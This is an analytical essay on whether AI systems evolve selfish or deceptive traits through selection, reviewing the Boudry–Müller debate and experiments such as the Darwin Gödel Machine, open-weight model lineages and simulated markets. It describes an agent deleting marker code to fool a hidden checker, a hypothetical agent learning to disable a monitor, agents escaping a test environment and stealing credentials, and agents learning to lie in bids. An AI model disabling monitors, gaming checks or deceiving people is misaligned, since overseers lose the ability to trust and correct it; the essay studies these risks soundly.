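In the original paper, Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", a reference to COVID-19. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while people had controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them. They meant that scientists had known all the conceivable routes for new diseases to pass from animals to people, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them.

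In *What Does AI Want?*, an answer on his blog, Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route. Many epidemiologists had expected the next pandemic to be influenza, and he says it will be equally hard to predict which feral AI systems might cause trouble. This point is reasonable but hard to reconcile with his confidence in domestication, which depends on people foreseeing what their selection will produce.

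He also accepts the argument that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour alone, but says that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years. The comparison leaves out that people copy a model so many times that even a very rare fault occurs often.

Both sides support banning the release of self-replicating AI agents. They disagree more sharply over whether today's AI systems deceive people.

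### Whether a deceptive model has anything at stake

Boudry uses the biological definition of deception, in which an animal deceives when it sends false information that helps it survive or reproduce. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but moths with more convincing wings leave more offspring. He argues that a language model gains no such advantage once it is deployed, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anybody.

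On this view, models only appear to deceive. They learned from text by people who lie and scheme, so they produce similar text when the context calls for it. As the Google researcher Séb Krier observed, a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write like one, and in a romance it will write declarations of love.

Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training. An AI agent might use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with variation. They are right that the origin makes no difference to the victim, since someone tricked into sending money loses the same amount either way. But the origin does affect what happens next, because selection will strengthen deception over the generations only if deceptive systems leave more copies than honest ones.

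Boudry's claim that nothing is at stake goes too far. Developers decide which models to release, retrain or abandon partly based on how the models behave. Boudry wrote in his earlier essay that companies retrain models that deceive, so deception seems to reduce their fitness. If it can, then a model's future copying depends on whether it deceives.

The words "once deployed" narrow his claim, and a single conversation will rarely determine what happens to a model. But what a model does in use can still shape its successors. In his plain-language summary of *The selfish machine*, Boudry notes that companies hurry to update chatbots that have encouraged suicide or urged a journalist to leave his spouse.

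A more defensible version of his claim is that developers currently select against deception when they detect it. Suppose a company trains 100 candidate models, ten of which mislead users, and its tests catch six of the ten. After the company discards those six, the share of misleading models falls from 10% to about 4%. But the four that remain mislead users in ways the tests can't detect. If their misleading answers also please users, the company may make more copies of them than of honest models.

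So testing can make deception rarer and harder to find. Retraining a model is less predictable than discarding it, because retraining changes the model. It might remove hidden deception along with the visible kind, or it might only teach the model to avoid whatever the tests catch.

In *The selfish machine*, Boudry and Friederich say that for a Darwinian explanation of deception to hold, AI systems would have to keep deceiving people over many generations, each slightly more selfish and dominant than the last, without their designers responding effectively. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. The slow pace of generations in large models supports their view. A company that released four new models a year would need more than twelve years to produce fifty generations. But system prompts could go through fifty generations much faster.

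They also argue that the fear of scheming AI is circular. An AI that hid its true motives to survive selection would already have to be selfish, so selection wouldn't explain where the selfishness came from. This argument applies to deception that an AI plans, but not to the kind that evolved in Avida, where organisms that halted on the test inputs had no motives to hide. Ofria designed that test and decided which mutants to delete, so even selection by a person with foresight produced misleading behaviour. But his organisms spread by copying themselves faster. A model that can't copy itself would have to gain from deception in some other way, such as through better test scores or more customers.

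### What selection acts on during training

Boudry found support in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, an essay by the researcher Eric Drexler (2025), who had reached similar conclusions independently. Drexler starts by asking what selection acts on. In nature, it acts on whole organisms. Every animal alive descends from ancestors that all survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else animals do.

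In AI development, selection acts on weights, architectures, training procedures and data. During training, a program runs the model on examples, measures its errors and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce them, repeating this an enormous number of times. A poor intermediate version doesn't die as a failed organism does, because the program uses its errors to work out the next adjustment. Success depends on how well the model performs the task, not on whether it continues to exist.

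Drexler adds that it is often unclear which entity would be preserving itself. One AI product may call on dozens of specialised models for brief tasks and shut each down afterwards. Many copies of a model may also share updates based on what they all encounter. Knowledge persists in such arrangements without any lasting individual that needs to survive. He therefore expects AI systems to show "responsive agency" by default, meaning they apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a task.

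Boudry makes a similar point about the word "goal". An evolved animal has drives that persist from one situation to another and serve its survival, whereas a program has narrow targets that depend on its task. Saying that a chess program wants to win can help predict its moves, but it would be wrong to infer that the program would resist being switched off. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, defends talk of AI motives as useful and predictive, though this defence holds only for the predictions people have checked.

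Drexler describes training accurately, but selection continues after training, when companies choose among finished systems. He compares this to breeding domestic animals, but warns that breeding AI to please people could damage people's judgment and values, much as social media companies caused addiction and polarisation by optimising for engagement. He thinks this may be more insidious than a rogue AI, because the harm comes from achieving the goals people chose. Boudry and Friederich's argument doesn't rule out this harm, since the systems causing it would be fully domesticated.

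### Dangerous goals without a struggle for survival

Other researchers expect AI to become dangerous even without evolution. According to the instrumental convergence argument, almost any goal gives an AI system reasons to stay in operation and acquire resources. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave this argument out of their case against Hendrycks.

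Drexler objects that the argument applies only to systems that act on long-term goals, not to systems that only reason about them. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x risk* similarly allows that instrumental convergence may hold only weakly, or may not apply to the goals that advanced AI is likely to have. But it adds that there may be pressures to build AI that acts on its own goals.

One such pressure is the demand for AI that can finish long tasks. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an essay on LessWrong, links this ability to behaviour that looks like wanting. An agent that completes a month-long project has to keep returning to its goal whenever something gets in the way. The essay grants that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or surrounding software gives them some. But developers of AI agents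 provide such prompts and software. Boudry quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who says that even a superintelligent AI would sit waiting for input. Even if that is true, people will probably give it input.

Training could also reward self-preservation by accident. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earned a reward. A monitoring program interrupts one run in ten, and only finished runs earn a reward. At first, the agent happens to disable the monitor in 1% of its runs. Those runs always finish, while only 90% of the others do, so runs with the monitor disabled make up about 1.1% of the rewarded runs. If each round of training makes the agent disable the monitor as often as it did in the previous round's rewarded runs, it will disable the monitor in half its runs after about 44 rounds.

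In this example, a behaviour multiplies inside a single model, and no agent reproduces or dies. The arithmetic resembles that of the corner-cutting agents. Drexler is right that the training objective doesn't include survival, but the agent still learns to avoid interruptions because they reduce its reward. The developer could stop this by withholding the reward from runs in which the agent tampered with the monitor, provided somebody noticed the tampering.

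AI systems could also learn self-preserving behaviour by imitating people. *Instrumental succession* (2026) usefully warns against assuming that AI will behave like living things, because natural selection shaped human goals while engineers build AI, but engineers train language models on text written by evolved beings who fear death and want power. Drexler accepts that models can learn these patterns and act on them. In a note, he also lists reinforcement learning and economic pressures as possible sources of self-preserving behaviour. He calls the result "contingent agency" and thinks people can correct it more easily than an evolved drive, because it depends on how they design and train AI.

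A reader of Boudry's blog pointed to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents stole credentials and kept moving to avoid detection, which the reader saw as self-preservation and replication. Agents can also evade detection to finish a task, so the incident is weak evidence of a drive to survive. It is much better evidence that agents can do serious harm without having competed to reproduce.

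Boudry and Friederich began their collaboration with different levels of concern about AI. In his summary of *The selfish machine*, Boudry reports that he has come to take evolutionary dangers more seriously. Friederich has become less worried that evolution will make AI selfish, but he still worries about other ways advanced AI could lead to disaster.

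## Do people still decide which AI systems are copied?

Boudry and Friederich expect AI to stay docile because people choose which systems leave copies. Müller and colleagues object that this reasoning applies to a company that keeps its models to itself, but much of the copying now happens elsewhere. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its weights), change it and pass it on, so users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread.

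They add that selection continues after the developer has finished. A company may train a model to be docile, but platforms may favour versions that keep people engaged or evade filters, and attackers will favour versions that attack well. Suppose one in a hundred of the variants that pass a company's tests can evade filters. If people downstream copy those variants 1.5 times as often as the rest, they will make up half of the population after about eleven rounds of copying. The company's tests would only delay their spread unless somebody downstream tests again.

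Boudry replies that people are still breeding AI systems even if many of them do it separately. Medieval farmers bred crops through countless separate decisions, often without a plan and with no central programme. He thinks a variety of breeders even makes it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish, since dog breeders selected for many different traits. If someone breeds an AI system to be addictive, Boudry blames the breeder's aims, as with tobacco companies that design cigarettes to hook smokers.

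Having many different breeders does not protect against a preference they all share. Suppose ten groups of users breed models for ten different jobs, but in each generation all ten make 5% more copies of models that flatter them. If half the models in each group flatter users at the start, about 73% will do so after twenty generations, whatever the group's job.

As long as people choose which AI systems to copy, laws aimed at people can change which systems spread, just as a government can tax or sue a tobacco company. It can't do the same to a virus, which spreads without anyone choosing to copy it.

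Whether to call such systems selfish matters less. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, the substance that makes it intoxicating. Boudry finds the question as misleading as saying that poodles manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs. But a chatbot that spreads by making its users dependent is selfish if judged by behaviour alone, no matter who copies it.

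### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Both sides cite the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks instead.

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. The agent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks. If the new agent can still edit code, the system tests it on fifty more and adds it to the archive, even if it scores worse than its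 parent. The language model never changes, so the agents inherit only the code around it.

The rule for picking parents favours agents with high scores and few existing offspring, so weaker lines still have a chance of being picked. The line that led to the best agent twice passed through versions that scored lower than their parents.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, success rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other things, the agents had learned to replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and to attempt a task several times and choose the best result.

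Selection made the Polyglot gain look larger than it was. On the small set of tasks used to choose which agents became parents, the best agent scored 38.0%, about seven points more than on the full set. The rest of the improvement seems real, because some of it carried over to unfamiliar tests. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, twice the original agent's score. The best agent from the Polyglot run gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original agent's 20.0%.

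An agent cheated when Zhang and colleagues tried a different score. The language model sometimes made up results for tools it had never run, including reports that all the tests had passed. The researchers ran the system for 150 rounds with a score from 0 to 2 for avoiding this. The agent's code put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. A checking program, hidden from the agents, looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model had imitated a tool's output.

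The checker relied on markers written by code that the agents could edit. One agent removed that code, despite instructions to leave the markers alone, so the checker found nothing wrong and the agent got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original code. Another agent, which had made real progress on the problem, scored 1.67. If the system had picked parents strictly in proportion to their scores, it would have picked the cheating agent about 20% more often than the other. Cheating was more common when agents could see the checker, but hiding it didn't prevent cheating, because agents could still edit the code that wrote the markers.

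Boudry is still right to call this breeding, because the agents couldn't change the score or the rule for picking parents. But the breeders got a trait they had explicitly told the agents to avoid. They could identify it because they had kept every agent's code and ancestry, which few people who modify a downloaded model will do.

Other systems give agents more of the work a breeder would do. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that agents in Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well whole branches of the family tree perform, instead of judging each agent alone.

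*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system closer to what Müller and colleagues fear, because its agents evolve together with their evaluators. People still design the system and can stop it, but they no longer set the standard that decides which agents have offspring. If the evaluators drift towards rewarding something useless or harmful, the agents will evolve to match, and people won't be able to tell from the agents' scores, which will still rise.

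### Family trees of open-weight models

No single person or organisation controls which open-weight models are copied and modified. Developers publish many of them on Hugging Face, where others download them, train them further and upload the results. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the site and reconstructed family trees from the parent models that developers had listed.

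The family tree for IBM's language model Granite 3.1 contained 147 models over five generations. The original had eighteen offspring. Five were fine-tuned, meaning somebody had trained them further, and the other thirteen were compressed to need less memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own. In the largest families, some lines were nearly forty generations long.

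Laufer and colleagues looked for heredity in the labels that accompany each model on Hugging Face, such as its licence, languages and task. Related models had much more similar labels than random pairs did. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation wouldn't produce. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each of its offspring changes ten. If the changes are random, each offspring shares 90 traits with its parent but usually only about 81 with a sibling. If all the offspring make the same eight changes and each adds two of its own, they still share 90 with the parent but about 96 with one another. The pattern therefore suggests that separate developers tend to change models in the same ways.

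Licences show this most clearly. The licence differed between parent and offspring in 15% of 320,065 pairs. The twenty most common licences can be ranked roughly from restrictive ones written by companies to permissive ones. This order matches the direction of 84% of the changes, whereas random changes would match it only about half the time.

Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the same agreement, which forbids certain uses. When the licence changed between a Gemma model and its offspring, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. Some of these changes may breach the original terms. If licences changed at the same 15% rate in every generation, only about 44% would remain unchanged after five generations. Developers therefore can't rely on a licence to control a model's descendants, because the people who modify the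 model may not pass the licence on.

Other labels changed in consistent directions. Original models often listed many languages, while their descendants tended to list only English. Documentation shrank to about half the parent's length on average, and roughly 30% of derived models had documentation labeled as automatically generated. This makes it harder to tell what a model inherited and what somebody changed.

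Laufer and colleagues suggest that market demand and developers' habits drive these trends. However, they compared offspring with their parents, which concerns changes during copying (the second term of the Price equation), and did not measure selection. To show selection, they would have to find that models with permissive licences leave more offspring than models with restrictive ones. A developer who trains a multilingual model on English text and labels the result "English" adds to the trend toward English even if English models have no advantage in being copied.

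It is also unclear whether to count a model's downloads, which measure how often people copy it as it is, or its offspring, which measure how often people build on it. The most downloaded model on the site detects explicit images, but the one with the most offspring was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images. A trait that increases one count may have no effect on the other.

Developers don't always report a model's parent, and changes to the site's forms may have produced some of the trends the study found. The researchers also didn't examine the models' weights or behaviour, so they can't say whether related models tend to be similarly deceptive or flattering.

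The data partly support both sides on control. Müller and colleagues are right that the original developer no longer decides what happens to an open-weight model. The shared trends also weaken Boudry's argument that many breeders will select for many different traits. But the study contains no sign that any model arranged its own copying, and the process it describes looks like selection by Boudry's medieval farmers, only faster. Müller and colleagues want complete central control, but it is too late for that with these models because a developer can't recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

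### Models and personas that users keep in circulation

Users can also influence whether a model stays available, even if they can't copy it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The campaign continued under the slogan #keep4o, but OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

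The protests and the reversal are documented. It is reasonable to infer that GPT-4o's manner caused the attachment, since many users said so, though others had simply built their work around the model. The claim that the model had evolved a defence against removal is much more speculative, because customers also protest the loss of products that have evolved no such defence. Coca-Cola, for example, brought back its old recipe in 1985, less than three months after replacing it.

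Attachment would act as a selection pressure only if models that inspire more of it left more successors. An earlier episode is better evidence that this could happen. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Users had rewarded answers they liked, and this made the model more flattering, although nobody at OpenAI wanted that. OpenAI could reverse the change because it controlled the only copies of the model.

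A persona, a character that a language model plays, is easier for users to copy because they can share it as text. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez describes personas that users presented online as conscious beings, mostly in conversations with GPT-4o. Many of these personas talked about the same themes, such as spirals and recursion. Some users posted prompts or longer documents meant to make a persona appear in other people's conversations, or to restore it if the original conversation ended. Lopez calls these texts "seeds" and "spores".

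Lopez observed posts, recurring themes and texts meant for copying. She inferred that the personas behave like parasites, using people to spread themselves at those people's expense. Like Tierra's parasites, a persona that can't copy itself could still spread by getting a user to copy it. The persona would also be selfish in the behavioural sense if users lost sleep, money or friendships in the process.

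Similar personas can come from the same model without descending from one another. If GPT-4o tended to talk about spirals whenever a long conversation turned mystical, thousands of users could have met much the same character independently. Public posts also over-represent people who are keen to spread a persona, and leave out everyone who closed the chat and forgot about it.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give the posted texts to new sessions of several models and give other sessions equally mystical texts by people who had never encountered the personas. If only the posted texts brought back a particular character, that would show heredity. To show selection, someone would also have to track many versions of the texts and find out whether those that urge readers to share them leave more copies. This is plausible, since chain letters have spread through such requests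 for generations, but Lopez's essay doesn't report how many copies each version left.

### What would show that people had lost control

Rana and Singh suggest that regulators ask whether an AI system can "become a lineage". They would check for five properties: the system can start new instances of itself; it passes on prompts, memories or code; it has ways to vary them; some variants do better than others; and it can act on the world through tools such as browsers and cloud accounts. The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least partial versions of most of these, but its researchers decided which agents had offspring. The checklist can therefore help identify systems that could evolve, but it doesn't cover who decides which versions are copied.

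One way to test whether people still control which AI systems are copied is to try to stop the copying. If the people who run a system withdraw it and the number of working copies falls, they were in control. For example, GPT-4o was no longer available in ChatGPT after OpenAI withdrew it. An open-weight model may stay in circulation after its developer withdraws it, but this does not show that people have lost control of selection, because others may be choosing to keep the model. Showing a loss of control would require evidence that copies kept appearing after those people had also tried to stop the copying.

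People could lose control of selection more gradually. The abstract of Müller and colleagues' paper, reprinted by The Living Library, says that "control erodes" in ecosystem scenarios. Suppose a company rates its agents for usefulness and intends to copy them on that basis alone. Among agents with the same rating, no other trait should then affect the number of copies. If agents missing from the company's inventory leave 20% more copies than equally useful agents on the list, something other than the company's judgement is affecting selection. The cause might only be that staff can't delete agents they don't know about. They can fix this with a better inventory, but until they do, selection will favour agents that stay off the list.

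Lineage records would make such comparisons possible. Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep these records for prompts, memories, adapters, merged models and settings. If the records also identified who or what approved each copy, a company could calculate what share of its agents exist because a person chose them. That share could fall a long way even if no agent escaped, because managers could let AI agents decide which other agents to run. The managers could take that decision back, at least at first. To know whether they still could, they would have to overrule the agents from time to time and check that the copies they had rejected were gone.

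## Do markets select for AI traits that nobody wanted?

People usually choose which AI systems to copy by judging a few things they can measure, such as price or sales, and they copy the systems' other traits too. Several research teams have studied the effects in simulated markets. Some bred populations of AI agents, while others let a single agent or model learn from its wins and losses, which can't show natural selection because selection requires a population.

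### Two markets for arithmetic

The clearest of these experiments is the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, whose agents differed only in their system prompts. Each run started with twenty agents, all built on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their prompts were reworded versions of one short text saying that the agent worked for an arithmetic service and should submit a number. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents separately answered the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

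Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 for a wrong answer and could write as much as they liked. In the other, they paid one unit per token, with no penalty for mistakes. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters removed it. They then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude reword its prompt, and started a new agent with the reworded prompt.

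At first, the average agent got 37% of the problems right. It needed 80% to break even in the market with fines, so it lost about 215 units a round there and went bankrupt in the fifth. In the market that charged for tokens, the average agent wrote 309 tokens, lost 209 units a round and also lasted about five rounds.

The experimenters ran each market ten times, along with a control in which no agent earned or paid anything and two randomly chosen agents were replaced every round. The averages were as follows.

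| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fines for errors** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Charge for tokens** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **Control** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market with fines, the surviving prompts contained instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. In the other market, they contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

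Accuracy may have risen in the control by chance or because of a bias in how Claude rewords prompts. Such a bias would also have raised accuracy in the market with fines and reduced the decline in the market that charged for tokens. In the market with fines, accuracy rose 57 percentage points from the first round but ended only 27 points above the control. In the market that charged for tokens, it fell 27 points from the first round and ended 57 points below the control. Both differences from the control are statistically significant. Answers also got longer in the market with fines, but this change is not statistically significant, so selection may not have caused it.

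The family trees also suggest strong selection in the market that charged for tokens. That market and the control each lost about two agents a round, but the control ended with an average of 6.7 of its founding lines and the market with 1.3. The market's largest line made up 93% of its final population.

### What the correlation did

The agents couldn't have planned to profit from wrong answers, because they didn't know the rules or their own results. The copy of Claude that reworded the prompts didn't know the rules either, because its instructions asked only for variation. An agent's prompt never changed, so the population changed only because some prompts disappeared and others were copied.

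Accuracy fell because agents that gave shorter answers tended to be less accurate. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between average answer length and accuracy was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the control, so the correlation came from the way the model does arithmetic and not from either market.

Suppose that the number of copies an agent leaves depends only on the length of its answers, that this relationship is linear, and that copying is faithful. Given such a correlation, the Price equation implies that each time selection shortens the average answer by one standard deviation, it also lowers average accuracy by 0.82 of a standard deviation. This happens even though accuracy itself does not affect how many copies an agent leaves.

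With a calculator, an agent could probably give a short answer that was also right, so charging for tokens might save money without doing harm. The side effects of a price therefore depend on how the model does the task, and someone who sets prices without knowing this can't predict them.

### How this differs from reward hacking

Agents that earn money with short, wrong answers seem to be reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task without doing it. The AI in the boat-racing game learned to do this in training, but no agent in the arithmetic market learned anything. Some agents happened to write little, stayed solvent for longer, and had their prompts copied.

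An experimenter could tell learning from selection by no longer removing and copying agents. If the same agents kept getting worse, they would be learning. If their behaviour stopped changing, selection would have caused the earlier decline.

The difference affects where to look for trouble. Signs of reward hacking may appear in an agent's reasoning or training record. Somebody who read everything the silent calculators wrote would find brief answers but no attempt to cheat. To find the cause, they would need to know which prompts were copied and what the agents using them were paid for.

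Learning and selection can also work together. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model wrote a cheat, and the scoring then favoured the agent that contained it.

### How far the result carries

Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one type of problem. They chose problems of medium difficulty so that accuracy could rise or fall. They compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. This was a breeder scenario because the experimenters set the rules.

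The experiment had no customers, which is its biggest difference from a real market. An arithmetic service that got 90% of its answers wrong would soon lose its customers. So the experiment shows that selection can produce a trait nobody asked for, but not how often this happens when customers can switch to another service.

One part of the design is realistic, however, because most companies that use language models pay by the token or limit how many a model can write. Many also use them for work that nobody checks, where the result is most likely to apply.

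### Models and agents that learn to win

Other experiments let AI systems learn to win over customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model further on the message most readers preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

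Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose by 188.6%, but from a low base, going from 1.7% to 4.8%. The same training reduced disinformation in Llama's posts from 7.8% to 5.5% and made them more popular.

More deception also didn't always come with more success. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about nine to fifteen per 1,024 products, but its sales barely increased. The paper's abstract also pairs some figures from different models. For example, it reports Llama's 4.9% gain in votes alongside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

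Human readers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training improved the pitches, but it doesn't show that false claims were the reason.

In this experiment, models learned one at a time. Readers chose messages, but the models did not compete to be copied. Selection among models would begin only if companies trained many models this way and kept or copied those that sold best.

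Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had AI agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of its real abilities, costs and schedule. A simulated client chose between two bidders based only on what they claimed. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. When the instructions didn't mention whether lying was allowed, this rewriting raised the win rates of six models from 2–10% to 20–48%.

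The agents were already lying before they changed anything, although the title suggests that they evolved to deceive. Depending on the model, they made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before the rewriting and in 90% to 98% afterwards. After the rewriting, they also lied more often within a session. For GPT-5, the share of turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a strategy that rare alternatives can't displace once most of a population uses it. Their experiment couldn't test this because it had no population. Each agent rewrote its instructions once, after thinking about how to win, so this was individual learning. Unlike the arithmetic agents, these agents knew they were competing and could have schemed.

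The comparison with honesty is also unclear. Agents guided towards honesty could still win, and Gemini won every contract with this guidance. The guided agents lied in fewer turns, but Gemini and Kimi told more separate falsehoods per session with guidance (over five) than without it (fewer than four).

Neither experiment modeled what happens after a sale. The client never found out whether the winning bidder could do the job, and the simulated shoppers never received a product. No seller that lied lost a repeat order or had to pay a refund. The results therefore describe markets without the main pressures that normally keep sellers honest.

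### Populations that learn to cooperate or exploit

An earlier experiment shows that the same selection rule can have opposite effects on different models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of twelve agents play a game in which one agent could give resources to another, who received twice the amount given. No two agents met again, so giving could benefit the donor only through reputation. After each generation, the half with the most resources survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions.

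Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five populations built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. First-generation agents in those three gave away at least half of their resources on average, while those in the other two gave slightly less. Populations built on GPT-4o became less generous in all five runs, and cooperation did not reliably grow in those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

This was selection between variants, but the agents also reasoned about how to survive, because they had been told that only the best half would. Vallinder and Hughes didn't run a control in which survival was random, so they couldn't rule out that Claude tended to write more generous strategies each time regardless of selection. Pilgrim and colleagues added such a control for this reason. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the experiment is weak evidence of how current models behave, but it is still a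 reason to doubt that results from one model apply to others.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated selection by 512 users. Each user had an AI assistant built on one of three models and had told it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. The assistants played games in groups. Each user then compared results with another user chosen at random, and sometimes switched to that user's model and instruction. The selection pressure was mild, with a 50% chance of switching if both users had done equally well and a 73% chance if the other user had done better by the largest possible margin.

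In one game, players chose whether to contribute to a fund that was doubled and shared equally. In another, a disaster struck unless half the group contributed. In the third, players shared a resource, such as a forest, that could run out. After 2,000 generations, the results depended heavily on group size. Welfare is the total payoff, scaled from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Cooperative users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Cooperative users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
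|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared fund** | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| **Avoiding disaster** | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| **Shared resource** | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

With the shared fund, a player loses more by contributing when the group is larger. A player who contributes one unit in a group of four gets half a unit back and loses the other half. In a group of 64, the player gets back only about 0.03 units and loses about 0.97. Yet everyone would earn twice as much if all contributed as if nobody did.

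Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of all users are cooperative, one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of cooperators, and its members will do well enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of cooperators.

This was selection between variants, since users copied some combinations of model and instruction more than others. Each assistant did what its user told it to do, but nobody wanted the result for the group.

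The games are very simple, though, and they leave out reputation and communication between the assistants. Willis and colleagues say their results indicate risks rather than predict what will happen.

Hardship alone doesn't amount to selection. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) reports that agents in a survival game traded most when food was moderately scarce and less when it was plentiful or very scarce, though most settings were run only once. The agents were responding to scarcity, not undergoing selection, because strategies didn't pass from one game to the next and so couldn't spread over generations.

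### Why competition can also favour safety

Buyers generally prefer products that work, and a company can lose customers if its AI gives bad advice. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a mathematical model to show how this can make competition favour safety. In it, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers wrong legal advice about cancellations, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers.

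Tsoy writes a firm's cost per unit of output as

c = a + b / N^β

Here *N* is the effective amount of data used for safety training, *b* is the size of the costs that this training can reduce, *β* measures how quickly those costs fall as *N* grows, and *a* is the remaining costs. If *β* is 0.5, a firm needs four times as much data to halve the cost of accidents.

A firm that lowers its costs by spending on safety also takes sales from its rivals. This gives it a reason to spend more on safety than would be most profitable for the industry as a whole, because the industry gains nothing when sales move from one firm to another. The language model's provider may spend too little, however, because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. In the economic model, a legal minimum standard increases safety spending, but a strict one lowers profits and could drive the provider out of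 the market.

This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that competition need not erode safety. But Tsoy's argument depends on accidents costing the firm money, and Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The result is also theoretical, with no data on what firms spend.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety if harm is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. They may also lose customers to less cautious rivals if they delay a release to do more testing. Several leading developers have adopted safety measures voluntarily, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

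### When the buyer can see the trait that matters

Buyers can judge some traits of an AI product before they buy it, such as price, speed and a friendly tone. They discover others through use, as when a program crashes or they find an error in a sum. They may never discover that legal advice was wrong, or that an agent behaves badly in rare circumstances. Competition favours safer products most reliably when buyers notice faults and can still switch.

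Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how much information buyers need. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without information about quality, people used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when such systems were common. When people could see each system's accuracy, though not the quality of its data, they avoided most of the bad systems, which helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.

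Even when participants could see both measures, they handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Participants also received accurate scores, whereas real sellers can publish only the flattering ones.

Independent checks can help. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that when restaurants' hygiene grades became easy to see, hygiene improved and customers moved to restaurants with better grades. Public report cards in healthcare, however, also led some providers to select their patients by risk. An AI company could similarly improve its published score by avoiding difficult cases.

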